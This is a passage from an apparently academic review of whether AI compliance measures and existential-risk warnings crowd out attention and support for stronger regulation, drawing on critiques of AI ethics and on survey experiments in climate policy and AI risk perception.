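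Munn recommends two kinds of alternative. One is broader work on "AI justice", which looks at power and oppression. The other is narrower work such as auditing, "datasheets" that record how a dataset was made and what its limits are, and better-balanced data for facial analysis. So in Munn's account, vague principles displace compliance measures as well as work on justice. Munn also cites with approval the view that a tight focus on bias distracts from questions of power, which is hard to reconcile with praise for work on balanced datasets.

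Defenders reply that many guidelines already call for audits and accountability, and that 73 of the 84 sets in one survey mention transparency. These points reasonably rebut the suggestion that the ideas are new, but they do not address the complaint that companies ignore the guidelines.

### Ticking boxes

Checklists are more specific than principles, so critics attack them for a different reason. A checklist is finite and written in advance, while the effects of an AI system depend on where people use it, how they adapt to it and what other systems they encounter, so the list will always miss some effects. Critics also claim that people who have answered every question feel that the system is safe, or at least that they have done their duty, and stop looking for anything else.

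The point about finite lists applies to testing in general. The London policy institute Chatham House doubts that any finite amount of testing could reveal all the ways a system will fail. A dataset that represents a population well today may stop doing so after demographic or economic change, and there are still gaps in the processes for making organisations act on audit results. Chatham House says explicitly that these limits are not a reason to abandon audits, only to avoid presenting them as a cure-all.

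People without a checklist also consider only a finite number of problems. Suppose a team discussing a product freely would think of eight possible harms, two of them societal. Given a list of 15 questions about narrow harms, the team works through all 15. If it then still raises the two societal harms, the list has added to the harms it considers. If it stops after the last question, the list has crowded out the two societal harms, even though the team has considered nearly twice as many problems. The list is equally incomplete in both cases, so we can't infer from its incompleteness whether crowding out has occurred.

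Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, like the critics, warn that organisations may misuse checklists that don't reflect the needs of the people who fill them in. They designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners, who saw checklists as a way to prompt discussion, turn improvised efforts into a regular process and support individuals who raise concerns. A checklist could provide that support by making it standard procedure to ask whether a product harms some users, so that an engineer who asks is less likely to look obstructive.

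The resulting *AI Fairness Checklist* advises teams to consider combinations of race, gender and age, because examining each group separately may hide harm to people who belong to several. This advice prompts teams to look beyond a simple audit, though still within the subject of fairness.

Other interviews, with 23 practitioners at 17 companies, found that where fairness work lacked money and incentives, staff often attached it to requirements that already applied, such as privacy assessments. In those companies, a compliance measure for one problem helped people work on another, which is crowding in on a small scale. It is less certain that the same approach would support a discussion of election manipulation or mass unemployment. Those harms may be beyond any product team's power to change, and a team that raises them is questioning the business rather than improving the product.

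Practitioners' opinions are evidence of what a checklist could do under good conditions. To learn what it does in practice, a researcher would have to compare teams with and without one, or at least read the completed forms. Conditions also vary, and general-purpose lists can be too remote from a particular product to be usable, so Madaio, Chen and colleagues studied how teams adapt a fairness checklist in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*. Adapting the list addresses this problem, but a team that can add relevant questions can usually also drop awkward ones.

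In a more recent reply, *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) describes training for engineers, ethics reviewers and policymakers that uses a checklist only in the first step of a longer exercise. The list is deliberately incomplete and is meant to help people who don't know where to begin. One of its seven areas is societal and environmental well-being, so it at least includes a subject that narrower lists omit.

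The training takes about three hours. After half an hour of theory, groups of up to seven people spend 90 minutes on a realistic case. They use the list to identify ethical issues, argue about which are most serious, connect each issue to a general requirement such as transparency, and choose measures to address it. If time remains, they look for conflicts, such as detailed audit logs that make an organisation more accountable but create privacy risks. Each group then defends its choices to the others. Prégent and Grinbaum present this discussion as their answer to the tick-box critique, since participants cannot finish the exercise just by answering the questions on the list.

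The design does address the psychological claim, although people may not carry the habit back to a workplace where nobody sets aside 90 minutes for debate. Its emphasis on priorities could also draw attention away from large risks. Prégent and Grinbaum reasonably tell participants to separate serious and complex issues from less urgent ones, because engineers cannot address everything equally fast. But participants may well rank a slow societal effect as less urgent every time if one product contributes very little to it.

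### False security

A further argument, about whole societies rather than companies and product teams, is that visible but ineffective governance makes people feel protected, so they press less for rules that would protect them. In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, Floridi applies this argument to international declarations on AI, such as the one 28 governments signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the one 88 countries and international organisations adopted in New Delhi in 2026. Floridi argues that governance of this kind can be worse than none and calls the effect a "governance illusion".

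Politicians and members of the public who do not follow AI ethics closely see a lot of activity and assume that somebody is in charge. Campaigners and experts know better, but they spend their limited time on advisory panels and drafting sessions. When they demand binding law, governments can reply that the work is already in progress.

Floridi does not think all non-binding rules have this effect. Decades of non-binding frameworks on data protection influenced the content of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Floridi calls such rules "iterative" and contrasts them with "substitutive" ones, which replace enforcement. A declaration is almost certainly substitutive if it has no expiry or review date, no timetable for a binding successor, no duties for identifiable actors and no monitoring. By that test, the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations are both substitutive.

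The argument depends on the empirical premise that apparent governance weakens people's demand for binding regulation, or leads them to do less to bring it about than they otherwise would. Showing that people overestimate how well the declarations protect them is not enough, because a voter may make that mistake and still vote as before if AI was never going to decide the vote. To matter in practice, this effect must also be large enough to change what governments do.

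The same test applies to campaigners' time. Suppose an advocacy group spends 600 hours a year on an official drafting panel. If it would otherwise have spent 150 hours campaigning for a binding law and the rest on unrelated projects, the campaign has lost 150 hours, not 600. If contacts made on the panel later save the group 200 hours of lobbying for the law, the campaign has a net gain of 50 hours.

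Floridi offers several kinds of support for the premise, but none establishes it. Research on risk communication shows that people pay less attention to repeated warnings when no consequences follow. But these people have stopped trusting the warnings, and someone who distrusts official declarations does not feel falsely secure. Floridi acknowledges that these are opposite effects, with informed people becoming sceptical and uninformed people overconfident. Human rights treaties are a closer comparison. Oona Hathaway found that, under some conditions, countries that ratified such treaties had worse records afterwards. Floridi calls the finding contested, and governments that planned to behave badly may have had more reason to sign.

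The remaining evidence is the history of the digital industry, where Floridi advised or belonged to several initiatives, including Google's short-lived council. From 2004 to 2019, companies produced codes of conduct and ethics boards that, in Floridi's judgement, never really changed behaviour at the top. An insider's admission of failure is good evidence that the measures were insufficient. It is harder to say whether they also reduced the demand for law, since the EU went on to adopt binding laws on digital services, competition and AI. Self-regulation may have postponed these laws, or its visible failure may have convinced people that they were needed. According to Floridi, evidence that successive declarations made binding agreements more likely would refute the argument.

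Most compliance measures also have features that the declarations lack. The EU's AI Act assigns duties to identifiable companies, and New York's law requires a new audit every year. Compliance measures could create false security in another way, if people assumed any system that genuinely passed a bias test was harmless in general. This argument depends on a similar premise about what people do after they hear that a system passed, and experiments can test it more easily than the effect of a summit.

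### Which critiques claim displacement

| Critique | What it says about sufficiency | What it says about crowding out | Support for the causal step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics washing, defined by behaviour | Conduct falls short of promises | Nothing | None needed |
| Limits of testing (Chatham House) | Finite tests miss some failures | Nothing | None needed |
| Escape from regulation (Wagner; Delacroix and Wagner) | Nobody can enforce voluntary ethics | Ethics takes the place of law and distracts from it | Examples, without a comparison |
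| Voluntary ethics as a distraction (Kuziemski) | Principles omit power and climate | Debate moves from politics to expert panels | A review showing omissions, and criticism of the EU guidelines |
| Uselessness (Munn) | Principles rarely change practice | Principles use up money and expertise | An assumption that resources are fixed |
| Tick-box ethics | Lists miss open-ended effects | Completing a list ends the search for other harms | A plausible account of how people feel |
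| False security (Floridi) | Declarations lack enforcement | Apparent governance lowers pressure for binding rules | Research on warnings and treaties, and the history of self-regulation |

Floridi comes closest to offering evidence that compliance measures crowd out attention to large societal risks, but that evidence comes from other fields or lacks a comparison with what would have happened without the measures. The replies that claim compliance measures increase this attention are no better supported. Practitioners told Madaio and colleagues what a checklist could do for them, and the idea that principles prepare a profession for binding rules is still a hypothesis.

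## Experiments on whether modest measures weaken support for stronger ones

The false-security argument assumes that people demand less regulation once they see a modest measure in place. Experiments test this assumption more directly than any other evidence does. Researchers tell one randomly chosen group about the measure, tell another group nothing, and compare the rules each group supports. Nearly all of these experiments concern the environment, though, so they apply to AI only by analogy.

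### Two opposed mechanisms

Suppose a chain of garden centres announces that it will stop selling an insecticide that harms bees. Customers may conclude that companies are already fixing the problem, and so support a legal ban less. But the announcement also suggests that gardeners can manage without the insecticide and that the chain won't fight a ban, which makes a ban look more feasible and so raises support for it.

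In *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, Kim, Macey and Underhill base a theory on this conflict. (ESG, short for "environmental, social and governance", is a common label for companies' voluntary efforts on such issues.) Besides need and feasibility, they consider whether voluntary efforts change how serious the problem seems or make a company more credible when it comments on a proposed law. Since these effects can offset each other, Kim and colleagues expected voluntary efforts to have little overall influence on support for regulation, and any influence to depend heavily on the circumstances.

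A small average effect can therefore hide large effects in opposite directions. Suppose the garden centres' announcement convinces 30 in every 100 people that companies are fixing the problem, and each of them lowers their support for a ban by 20 points on a 100-point scale. It also convinces 45 in every 100 that a ban is feasible, and each of them raises their support by 20 points. The first effect lowers average support by 6 points and the second raises it by 9, for a net gain of 3. If everyone had already known that the industry would accept a ban, they would have learned little about feasibility from the announcement, and average support might have fallen by nearly 6 points.

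### Individual-level and system-level remedies

Chater and Loewenstein (2022) make the broadest version of the crowding-out charge in *The i-Frame and the s-Frame*. Both are behavioural scientists who long believed that governments could solve many social problems cheaply by changing how individuals behave, a view they now call a mistake. In their terms, an "i-frame" remedy helps individuals choose better within the existing rules, for example by enrolling workers in a pension plan they are free to leave. An "s-frame" remedy changes the rules, for example by raising state pensions.

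Chater and Loewenstein complain that individual-level remedies have had disappointingly small effects and, more importantly, that they deflect attention and support from system-level policies. Their examples are climate change, obesity, retirement saving and plastic waste. They add that corporate opponents of regulation and taxation have long wanted the public to think about these problems in individual terms. The National Rifle Association's old slogan that "guns don't kill people, people kill people" similarly directs attention away from gun laws.

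Experiments mostly test whether people are less willing to support a costly policy when they know a cheap one is available. They show little about how legislators and researchers divide their time.

Compliance measures only partly fit Chater and Loewenstein's contrast between individual-level and systemic remedies. A bias audit resembles an individual-level remedy because it leaves the wider system unchanged, including employers' reliance on the same vendor. But it is not one in their sense, because it imposes a duty on the company rather than on the job applicant.

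Chater and Loewenstein's article appeared with dozens of pages of commentary. Newell and Greenwell (2023) called the evidence of displacement limited. They argued that opportunities to reform a system are rare and that individual-level measures can lay the groundwork for them, but agreed that behavioural scientists should consider contributing more to reform. Other commentators called the contrast between individual-level and system-level measures a false dichotomy, or argued that system-level policies can fail without individual-level measures.

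In their response, Chater and Loewenstein name Hallsworth, Sunstein and Thaler as the commentators who thought their concerns misplaced or overplayed, and say that many more supported the central idea. Sunstein also criticised the article elsewhere, drawing on the economist Albert Hirschman's account of the stock arguments against reform: that it will backfire, achieve nothing or endanger something valuable. Chater and Loewenstein replied with an essay. The crowding-out charge resembles the argument that a policy will backfire, but some policies do backfire, so the resemblance doesn't show whether the charge is true.

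### Voluntary action by companies

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested whether companies can use modest voluntary programmes to avoid much stricter laws. The experiments covered voters, activists and government officials, three groups that demand environmental regulation. The bird conservation society Audubon helped with the study of activists. In all three groups, relatively modest programmes made people less inclined to seek stringent regulation, such as a complete ban on neonicotinoids, a class of insecticides that harm bees.

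In the 2017 working paper, Malhotra and colleagues reported that the effect appeared "only when nearly all companies" in an industry joined. In the published article, they wrote that the effects were strongest when all companies joined, which leaves open whether partial participation also has some effect.

Either version limits what companies can achieve by this strategy. For example, ten firms could each spend $5 million a year on a voluntary programme to prevent a law that would cost each of them $20 million. All ten gain if they all join. But each would prefer to let the other nine pay, and if several stay out, the public may demand the law anyway. The firms therefore need a way to hold one another to the programme, such as a trade association that can expel members.

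Successful preemption is not always a loss to society, because a voluntary programme might achieve most of what a law would at a lower cost. Critics of ethics washing are concerned with programmes that achieve little and still weaken demand for a law. Their best experimental support is Malhotra and colleagues' finding that fairly modest programmes weakened that demand.

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found the opposite effect in two studies of politically contested practices, such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. A company's announcement that it would adopt such a practice could increase support for a law making it compulsory, and the effect varied with people's political orientation. Kim and colleagues describe a moderate increase, particularly among conservatives. A plausible explanation is that conservatives give more weight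 to a signal from business that a rule is workable.

These results do not necessarily conflict. The announcements in Dana and Nadler's study came from individual companies. Such announcements show that a practice is possible but leave most of the industry unchanged. If a whole industry changes, a law has less left to do.

Kim and colleagues then ran two studies with more than 2,800 people, in samples designed to represent the US population. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only favourable results. They used companies' real publicity material and rules that legislators had proposed or enacted.

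Kim and colleagues tested whether Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste affected support for a "bottle bill", a law under which customers pay a deposit and get it back when they return the bottle. Some participants read about the pledges and others did not. The researchers also told some participants that Coca-Cola supported a proposed bill, others that it opposed the bill, and the rest nothing about its position. They could do this without deceiving anyone because the company has supported such bills in some places and opposed them in others. The pledges had no statistically significant effect on support for the bill. They made Coca-Cola seem more moral and credible, but did not make it noticeably better at persuading people for or against the bill.

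Kim and colleagues designed the other study to make opinions as easy to change as possible. They chose neonicotinoids because few people have firm views about them and because Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest crowding-out effect on that issue. Participants read about Walmart's efforts to protect bees, along with an endorsement from the environmental group Friends of the Earth. Everyone also read arguments against regulation, so that they would feel free to oppose it. They then rated their support for a ban on lawn and garden use, a full ban and a labelling requirement.

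Support was about 3 points out of 100 higher among people who had read about Walmart's efforts than among those who had not. The rise was about 5 points when Kim and colleagues compared each person's own answers with and without the information. They consider the 3-point difference, about one-seventh of a standard deviation, too small to matter in practice.

They also found signs of both mechanisms. People who had read about Walmart's efforts thought the company was less likely to oppose the rules, and people who thought so tended to support the rules more. Those who had read about Walmart were also more likely to think the problem was already being fixed, and people who thought that tended to support the rules less. The random assignment shows that the material changed these beliefs, but not that the beliefs changed support, because someone who already wants a ban may also be more inclined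 to believe that Walmart would accept it.

Kim and colleagues also tried to replicate the finding that action by an entire industry crowds out support for regulation. They found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support fell by less than 2 points out of 100, a marginally significant result. They compared each person's answers under different conditions, a method that can understate an effect if people try to appear consistent. This is less of a concern than usual here because they found the larger of the two Walmart effects with the same method.

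The replication makes it doubtful that industry-wide action has a large effect on ordinary voters. Its sample did not include activists or officials, so it has no bearing on the result for them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their studies show little about whether voluntary efforts help companies lobby regulators directly, or whether such efforts persuade activists to campaign for changes at individual companies instead of new laws.

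### A green-energy default and a carbon tax

The strongest experimental evidence of crowding out comes from six experiments published in 2019. The modest measure was a government policy known as a "nudge", which changes how people encounter a choice but leaves every option open. Electricity companies would enrol households in a renewable energy plan by default, and any household could opt out. The stronger policy was a carbon tax, set at $40 per ton in the initial experiments.

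In the first experiment, the researchers asked 201 people to imagine themselves as policymakers. Half could introduce the tax or do nothing, of whom 70.3% chose the tax. The other half could introduce the tax, the default, both or neither, and 55% chose the tax, with or without the default. Because this second group could choose both measures, the drop wasn't simply a result of having to pick one.

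In some later experiments, the researchers told participants that the tax would make transport, heating and other goods more expensive. In others, they had some participants decide on the tax before considering the default. The table gives the share of participants who supported the carbon tax in each comparison.

| Participants and design | Tax offered alone or first | Default offered alongside or first |
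|---|---|---|
| 201 people | 70% | 55% |
| 800 people: costs of the tax not stressed | 72% | 63% |
| Same experiment: costs stressed | 46% | 38% |
| 802 people: costs stressed, green-energy default | 45% | 26% |
| Same experiment: retirement-saving default instead | 44% | 44% |
| 1,208 people, about half asked about climate policy: order varied | 61% | 43% |
| 641 alumni of a public policy school: order varied | 76% | 59% |
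| Final experiment: order varied | 70% | 60% |

Support for the tax was lower in every comparison that involved the green-energy default, but in three of them (both versions of the 800-person experiment and the final one) the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level. The pooled climate results show a clear effect of 0.30 standard deviations, about twice the size of the Walmart effect and in the opposite direction. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the default reduced support by about 8 percentage points in one experiment and 19 in another, even though the costs of the tax were stressed in both cases.

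A default for retirement saving left support for the carbon tax unchanged. This result matters for AI because it suggests that a modest measure weakens support for a stronger one only when it seems relevant to the same problem, and not because any policy reduces people's general willingness to support government action. The effect also occurs outside climate policy. The retirement default reduced support for expanding Social Security, the US state pension, from 59% to 41% when people considered the default first.

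The displacement also went in only one direction. About 86% supported the green-energy default whether they considered it before or after the tax. If people merely lost interest after approving one policy, considering the tax first should also have reduced support for the default. The pattern may differ elsewhere. In a survey experiment in Hangzhou, China, a carbon tax and a scheme rewarding low-carbon behaviour each reduced support for the other.

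The researchers attribute the effect to false hope. In their account, people who worry about climate change but do not want to pay much to prevent it are tempted to overrate a painless policy. Participants generally rated the default as at least as effective as the tax, although the tax would cut emissions far more. But even participants who knew that the tax was more effective were less likely to choose it when the default was available. Stressing the tax's costs didn't enlarge the effect either, which is some evidence against an explanation based on avoiding those costs.

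The final experiment tested two remedies. When people considered the default before the tax, 60% supported the tax. When the researchers added that the default would have only a small effect and that most emissions come from other sources, support for the tax was 72%. That was about the same as among people who considered the tax first, so explaining the default's limits removed the crowding out in this experiment. Telling people that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes raised support to 73%. Neither message significantly changed support for the default.

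An audit certificate could carry a similar statement, for instance that the auditor only compared selection rates between groups. The carbon tax experiments don't show whether such a label would work for AI, but it would be cheap to test.

The choices were hypothetical, and most participants were online workers paid 50 cents for a survey of about five minutes. The results from the alumni are somewhat reassuring, because most had a master's degree and 54% said their work involved or had involved public policy, yet the default still reduced their support for the tax by 17 percentage points. The researchers also found crowding out when they looked only at those with policy experience.

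A few differences might explain why the default reduced support for stronger action and Walmart's efforts did not. A company that changes its own conduct signals that it can live with regulation, while a government that adopts a painless policy gives no such signal about a painful one. A carbon tax also visibly costs the people answering the survey, who may welcome an excuse to avoid it, whereas a ban on a garden insecticide costs most of them very little. No single experiment varied all these features, so these explanations are guesses.

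### A null result in Australia and Iran

Some later researchers have not found crowding out. In *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025) tested whether reading about lifestyle changes makes people less supportive of government action on climate change. They chose two very different countries, including Iran, because most earlier research came from Western societies. They thought Iranians might turn to personal action because political and economic conditions make large reforms difficult.

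In the first experiment, 303 Iranians and 308 Australian students each rated the effectiveness of ten climate measures. Some participants saw eight individual actions and two government policies, others saw the reverse, and a control group saw five of each. Everyone then rated their support for policies such as carbon taxes and investment in public transport. Ghasemi and colleagues found no sign that seeing more individual actions reduced this support.

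A second experiment, with 624 members of the Australian public, was more likely to reveal any crowding out. Each participant saw only individual actions, only government policies, or a science quiz with no climate measures. All the measures concerned energy, so the individual actions overlapped with the policies they might displace. Support for government policies again did not fall. Participants regarded individual actions as moderate substitutes for systemic change, but Darnell (2025) reports in *Does individual climate action distract from the big picture?* that they strongly supported systemic solutions regardless of how they saw the relationship.

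The study counts against a large effect in Australia, but a small one could have gone undetected. If its groups were equal in size, the second experiment had about 208 people in each. Groups of that size would reveal an effect of 0.30 standard deviations, the average in the carbon tax experiments, about 86% of the time, but an effect half as large only about a third of the time. The groups in the first experiment were about half the size, so the chance of detecting even the larger effect in either country was little better than 50%.

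It also tested something different from the carbon tax experiments, in which participants decided whether to introduce a policy while an easier government policy was on offer. Ghasemi and colleagues' participants rated the effectiveness of various measures and later rated their support for policies on a scale. Someone can give every policy a high rating without thinking about priorities. Asking people to rank the policies or spend a limited budget on them might have revealed a shift that ratings don't show.

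Ghasemi and colleagues list earlier findings on both sides. In one experiment, people who completed a checklist of energy-saving actions became less supportive of raising carbon taxes. This finding is particularly relevant to compliance measures because the modest step was a checklist. In another experiment, people who recalled their past environmental actions also became less supportive of a carbon tax at first, but the effect disappeared, and even reversed, when they reflected on how those actions fitted their values. So the same step can weaken or strengthen support, depending on whether people see it as progress or as an expression of their values.

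The list also includes five experiments that Chater and Loewenstein published with two colleagues in 2023. People who saw individual-level remedies then proposed more individual-level remedies than people who saw system-level ones. They also held individuals more responsible and governments less responsible. These experiments come closest to testing attention rather than support, and their results fit the suggestion that the remedies people have in mind limit the problems they notice.

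Researchers on each side have tended to find what they expected. Newell, who called the evidence of displacement limited, is one of Ghasemi's co-authors, and Chater and Loewenstein took part in the 2023 experiments. A study that both sides designed together would be more convincing than another from either alone, though this is no reason to distrust either side. The two sides may not disagree much in practice, since Ghasemi warns communicators that presenting individual actions as a substitute for systemic policies could reduce support for larger reforms.

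### Whether the results carry over to AI

One experiment concerns AI, although it tested good news about the technology rather than a compliance measure. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a short text on how AI can save energy in buildings, a short text on how much electricity AI uses, or, in the control group, neither. Whether the texts came from a scientist or a journalist made little difference overall.

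The positive text moved beliefs about AI's effect on the environment by about 20 points on a scale from −100 to 100. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, which averaged about 42 in the control group, fell by only 4.2 points, which was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.069). The journalist's version alone lowered support by 6 points (p = 0.034), but Brodeur and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. An ordinary two-sided test would roughly double that p-value, to above 5%. The negative text raised support by 5.4 points.

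This evidence is indirect. Nobody told participants that a company or government had acted on a problem, so the experiment reveals little about how people react to such action. The regulation was also purely environmental. A direct test would involve telling some people that hiring tools must now pass a bias audit, then asking everyone about rules on election manipulation or catastrophic risks. Still, the experiment gives a hint about scale, since reassurance that changed beliefs about AI a good deal changed support for regulation only about a fifth as much.

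Whether the other results apply to AI depends largely on what people see as the same problem. In most of the experiments, the modest measure and the stronger one targeted the same harm, such as carbon emissions. The crowding-out claim about AI usually involves two different harms, such as biased hiring and damage to elections. If people think of AI as one problem, a bias audit might work like the green-energy default and make them feel that somebody is dealing with it. If they think of hiring and elections as separate problems, the audit might work like the retirement default, which did not affect support for the carbon tax.

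Brodeur and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether reading about one use of AI changes attitudes toward AI more broadly. The text about energy-saving buildings made people more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription, from which the researchers infer that consumers group very different technologies together as "AI". But it did not noticeably improve their view of AI's impact on humanity, whereas the negative text worsened that view by 10.5 points. If bad news about AI affects opinions on other AI topics more than good news does, an audit that exposes bias could raise concern about AI in general, while one that finds none would do little to lower it. However, the negative text described AI in broader terms than the positive one, which may explain the difference.

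If Malhotra and colleagues are right, a modest measure must also have industry-wide participation to weaken support for stronger ones. A single vendor's checklist would not meet this condition, but a joint commitment by nearly all the leading AI developers might, if the public regards those developers as the whole industry. A legal requirement such as New York's covers every employer in the city that uses the tools in question, so nobody can point to companies that stayed out. But it is a government policy rather than a voluntary programme, so the green-energy default is a closer comparison.

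The effect also depends on how firmly people hold their opinions. Kim and colleagues found only a small effect even on insecticides, where few people have firm views. One short text shifted views on AI's environmental impact by 20 to 30 points, but views on regulating AI companies moved much less. An audit requirement is unlikely to change the minds of people who have already decided they want strict rules for AI, but those who have barely thought about the subject may react as participants did to the carbon tax.

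Strong crowding out is less likely for AI because, unlike the costs of a carbon tax, the direct costs of rules on election manipulation or dangerous AI models would fall mainly on technology companies. The public therefore has less reason to prefer a painless alternative. That could change if people came to believe that strict rules would deprive them of useful products or their jobs.

Experiments also ensure that everyone hears about the modest measure, which rarely happens outside them. Suppose a bias-audit law lowers support for broader AI rules by 10 points among adults who know about the law, but only 3% do. Average support would fall by 0.3 points, too little for an ordinary poll to detect. The experiments also record reactions within minutes, but support can change with experience. In a laboratory market with a simplified congestion charge, participants opposed the charge at first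 but came to support it after seeing it work.

Officials, legislators and campaigners are much more likely than the public to know about a bias-audit law, and a small shift in their support could matter more than a large shift in the public's. The evidence on these groups is thin, but the two main sources both found crowding out: Malhotra and colleagues' experiments on activists and officials, which Kim and colleagues did not try to repeat, and the carbon tax experiment with policy school alumni.

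## Experiments on attention to AI risks

Critics of compliance measures say that work on narrow harms takes attention away from large risks. Others say that warnings about AI wiping out humanity distract people from the harms it already causes. Both arguments assume that people have a roughly fixed amount of attention for AI, so more concern about one danger leaves less for another. Researchers have tested this assumption more directly for extinction warnings than for compliance measures.

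### The Distraction Argument

The charge against extinction warnings appears mostly in opinion pieces and interviews, such as a 2023 editorial in *Nature* and remarks by the AI researcher Timnit Gebru. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call it the Distraction Argument and restate it as two premises and a conclusion. One premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

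- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives come to dominate policy debates, in which they argue for self-regulation.
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Politicians concentrate on bills about AI that does not exist yet.

The other premise is that these effects, if they occur, distract from the harms of today's AI. The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so Swoboda and colleagues examine whether they are. For each effect, they ask whether it has happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

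Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. But the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and it could also explain why more people began to worry about extinction. Technology executives are prominent in policy debates, as tobacco and energy executives were before them, though the earlier executives usually played down the risks of their products. Swoboda and colleagues grant that an executive who campaigns for self-regulation may distract legislators, but reply that companies do this in many industries, with or without a debate about extinction.

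They find little evidence that AI companies steer discussion towards the future. In 2024, when Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, the company's chief executive called the results unacceptable and took the feature offline. Emphasizing the risk of extinction would also be a risky way to avoid regulation, since frightened legislators might act sooner. That year, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

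The California example counts against the Distraction Argument. The bills on current problems became law and the bill on catastrophe did not, which looks like what critics of compliance measures fear. But it is not evidence of crowding out, because nothing suggests that Newsom would have signed the vetoed bill if the others had not existed. He objected that it would burden the state's AI companies and that it overlooked smaller models, which might prove just as disruptive.

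Swoboda and colleagues' most general objection is that attention and resources are not always zero-sum. Regulating current harms may also make a catastrophe less likely, and worry about catastrophe may lead people to consider many ways AI could go wrong. They concede that some distraction is possible. For example, a developer could spend money removing biased material from training data, which some people who worry about extinction would consider useless for preventing it.

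They conclude that claims of distraction are "largely unsupported", which is weaker than saying they are false. Much of their evidence shows that politicians and companies still pay attention to current harms, but not how much attention those harms would have received without the debate about extinction.

### Rivalry between camps

People who warn about extinction from AI and people who study bias in AI are perhaps fighting over influence rather than attention. They often belong to rival camps. When a government acts on one camp's warnings, that camp's members gain status, and officials may take their other opinions more seriously too. The rival camp loses influence even if the public worries about its issues as much as before. News stories about hospital infections and hospital waiting times also compete for space, but few people complain that the first distracts from the second. The same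 patients' groups tend to care about both problems, and a scandal about either makes editors more interested in hospitals.

This would explain why people rarely complain of distraction when the advocates of two causes are allies. But the explanation is hard to test, and it is unfair to some critics. People who consider extinction warnings baseless have a simpler reason to complain, because they think any time officials spend on them is wasted. Attention can also be limited by staffing. A newspaper with one technology reporter cannot investigate hiring software while that reporter is writing about extinction, though it could assign a second reporter.

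If the dispute is about influence, compliance measures might affect large risks for reasons largely unrelated to public concern. A bias-audit law creates jobs and official roles for fairness specialists, and legislators might then turn to them for advice on AI in general. Surveys of the public would not detect this, since most respondents belong to neither side of the dispute.

### Headlines about extinction

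In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the Distraction Argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance.

Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short lead texts: one group read about existential threats from AI, another about immediate risks, and the third about benefits. The control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not in style.

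Participants then rated possible outcomes of AI. In Study 1, they rated "capability", meaning how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how probable an outcome is with how serious it would be, so in Study 2 participants separately rated the likelihood of each outcome within ten years and its impact if it occurred. Study 3 included all three measures.

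The headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. If people had a fixed amount of attention for AI risks, their concern about immediate risks should have fallen. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of those risks.

| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | P-value | Adjusted P-value |
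|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The adjusted P-values account for the number of hypotheses tested. Study 2 alone had 27, so even if the headlines had no effect, one or two results would probably have looked significant at the 5% level by chance.

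Six of the seven effects are positive, and the only one that remains significant after adjustment is an increase in concern, which is crowding in. The one negative effect is a fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate risks in Study 2. It narrowly misses the 5% threshold after adjustment, which is not enough reason to dismiss it, but Study 3 gives a better reason for doubt because it did not replicate the fall. Its estimate was slightly positive, with a P-value that implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, which excludes a fall of 0.42.

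Something particular to Study 2 might still explain the fall. Half of its participants were British, and each participant rated only one randomly chosen statement about immediate risks, whereas participants in Study 3 rated all of them.

As in the Australian and Iranian experiments on climate policy, ratings are weak evidence of people's priorities. Participants in Study 3 thought immediate risks were more likely than existential ones but rated the potential impact of both about the same. People who give similar impact scores to biased software and a catastrophe for humanity may not be comparing the two. Participants in Studies 1 and 2 also ranked outcomes and were given a petition to sign. These measures might be better evidence of priorities, but the article concentrates on the ratings.

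Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of systematic distraction. The commentary *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further and cites the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments make a large effect on individual readers unlikely, but they measured only how people answered just after reading five headlines.

### Headlines about present harms

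The group that read only about immediate risks offers the closest available test of whether attention to narrow harms crowds out concern about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi plot each group's ratings of existential risk in Study 3 but do not report how much the headlines about immediate risks changed those ratings. The data and code are public on Harvard Dataverse, so another researcher could estimate the effect without running a new experiment.

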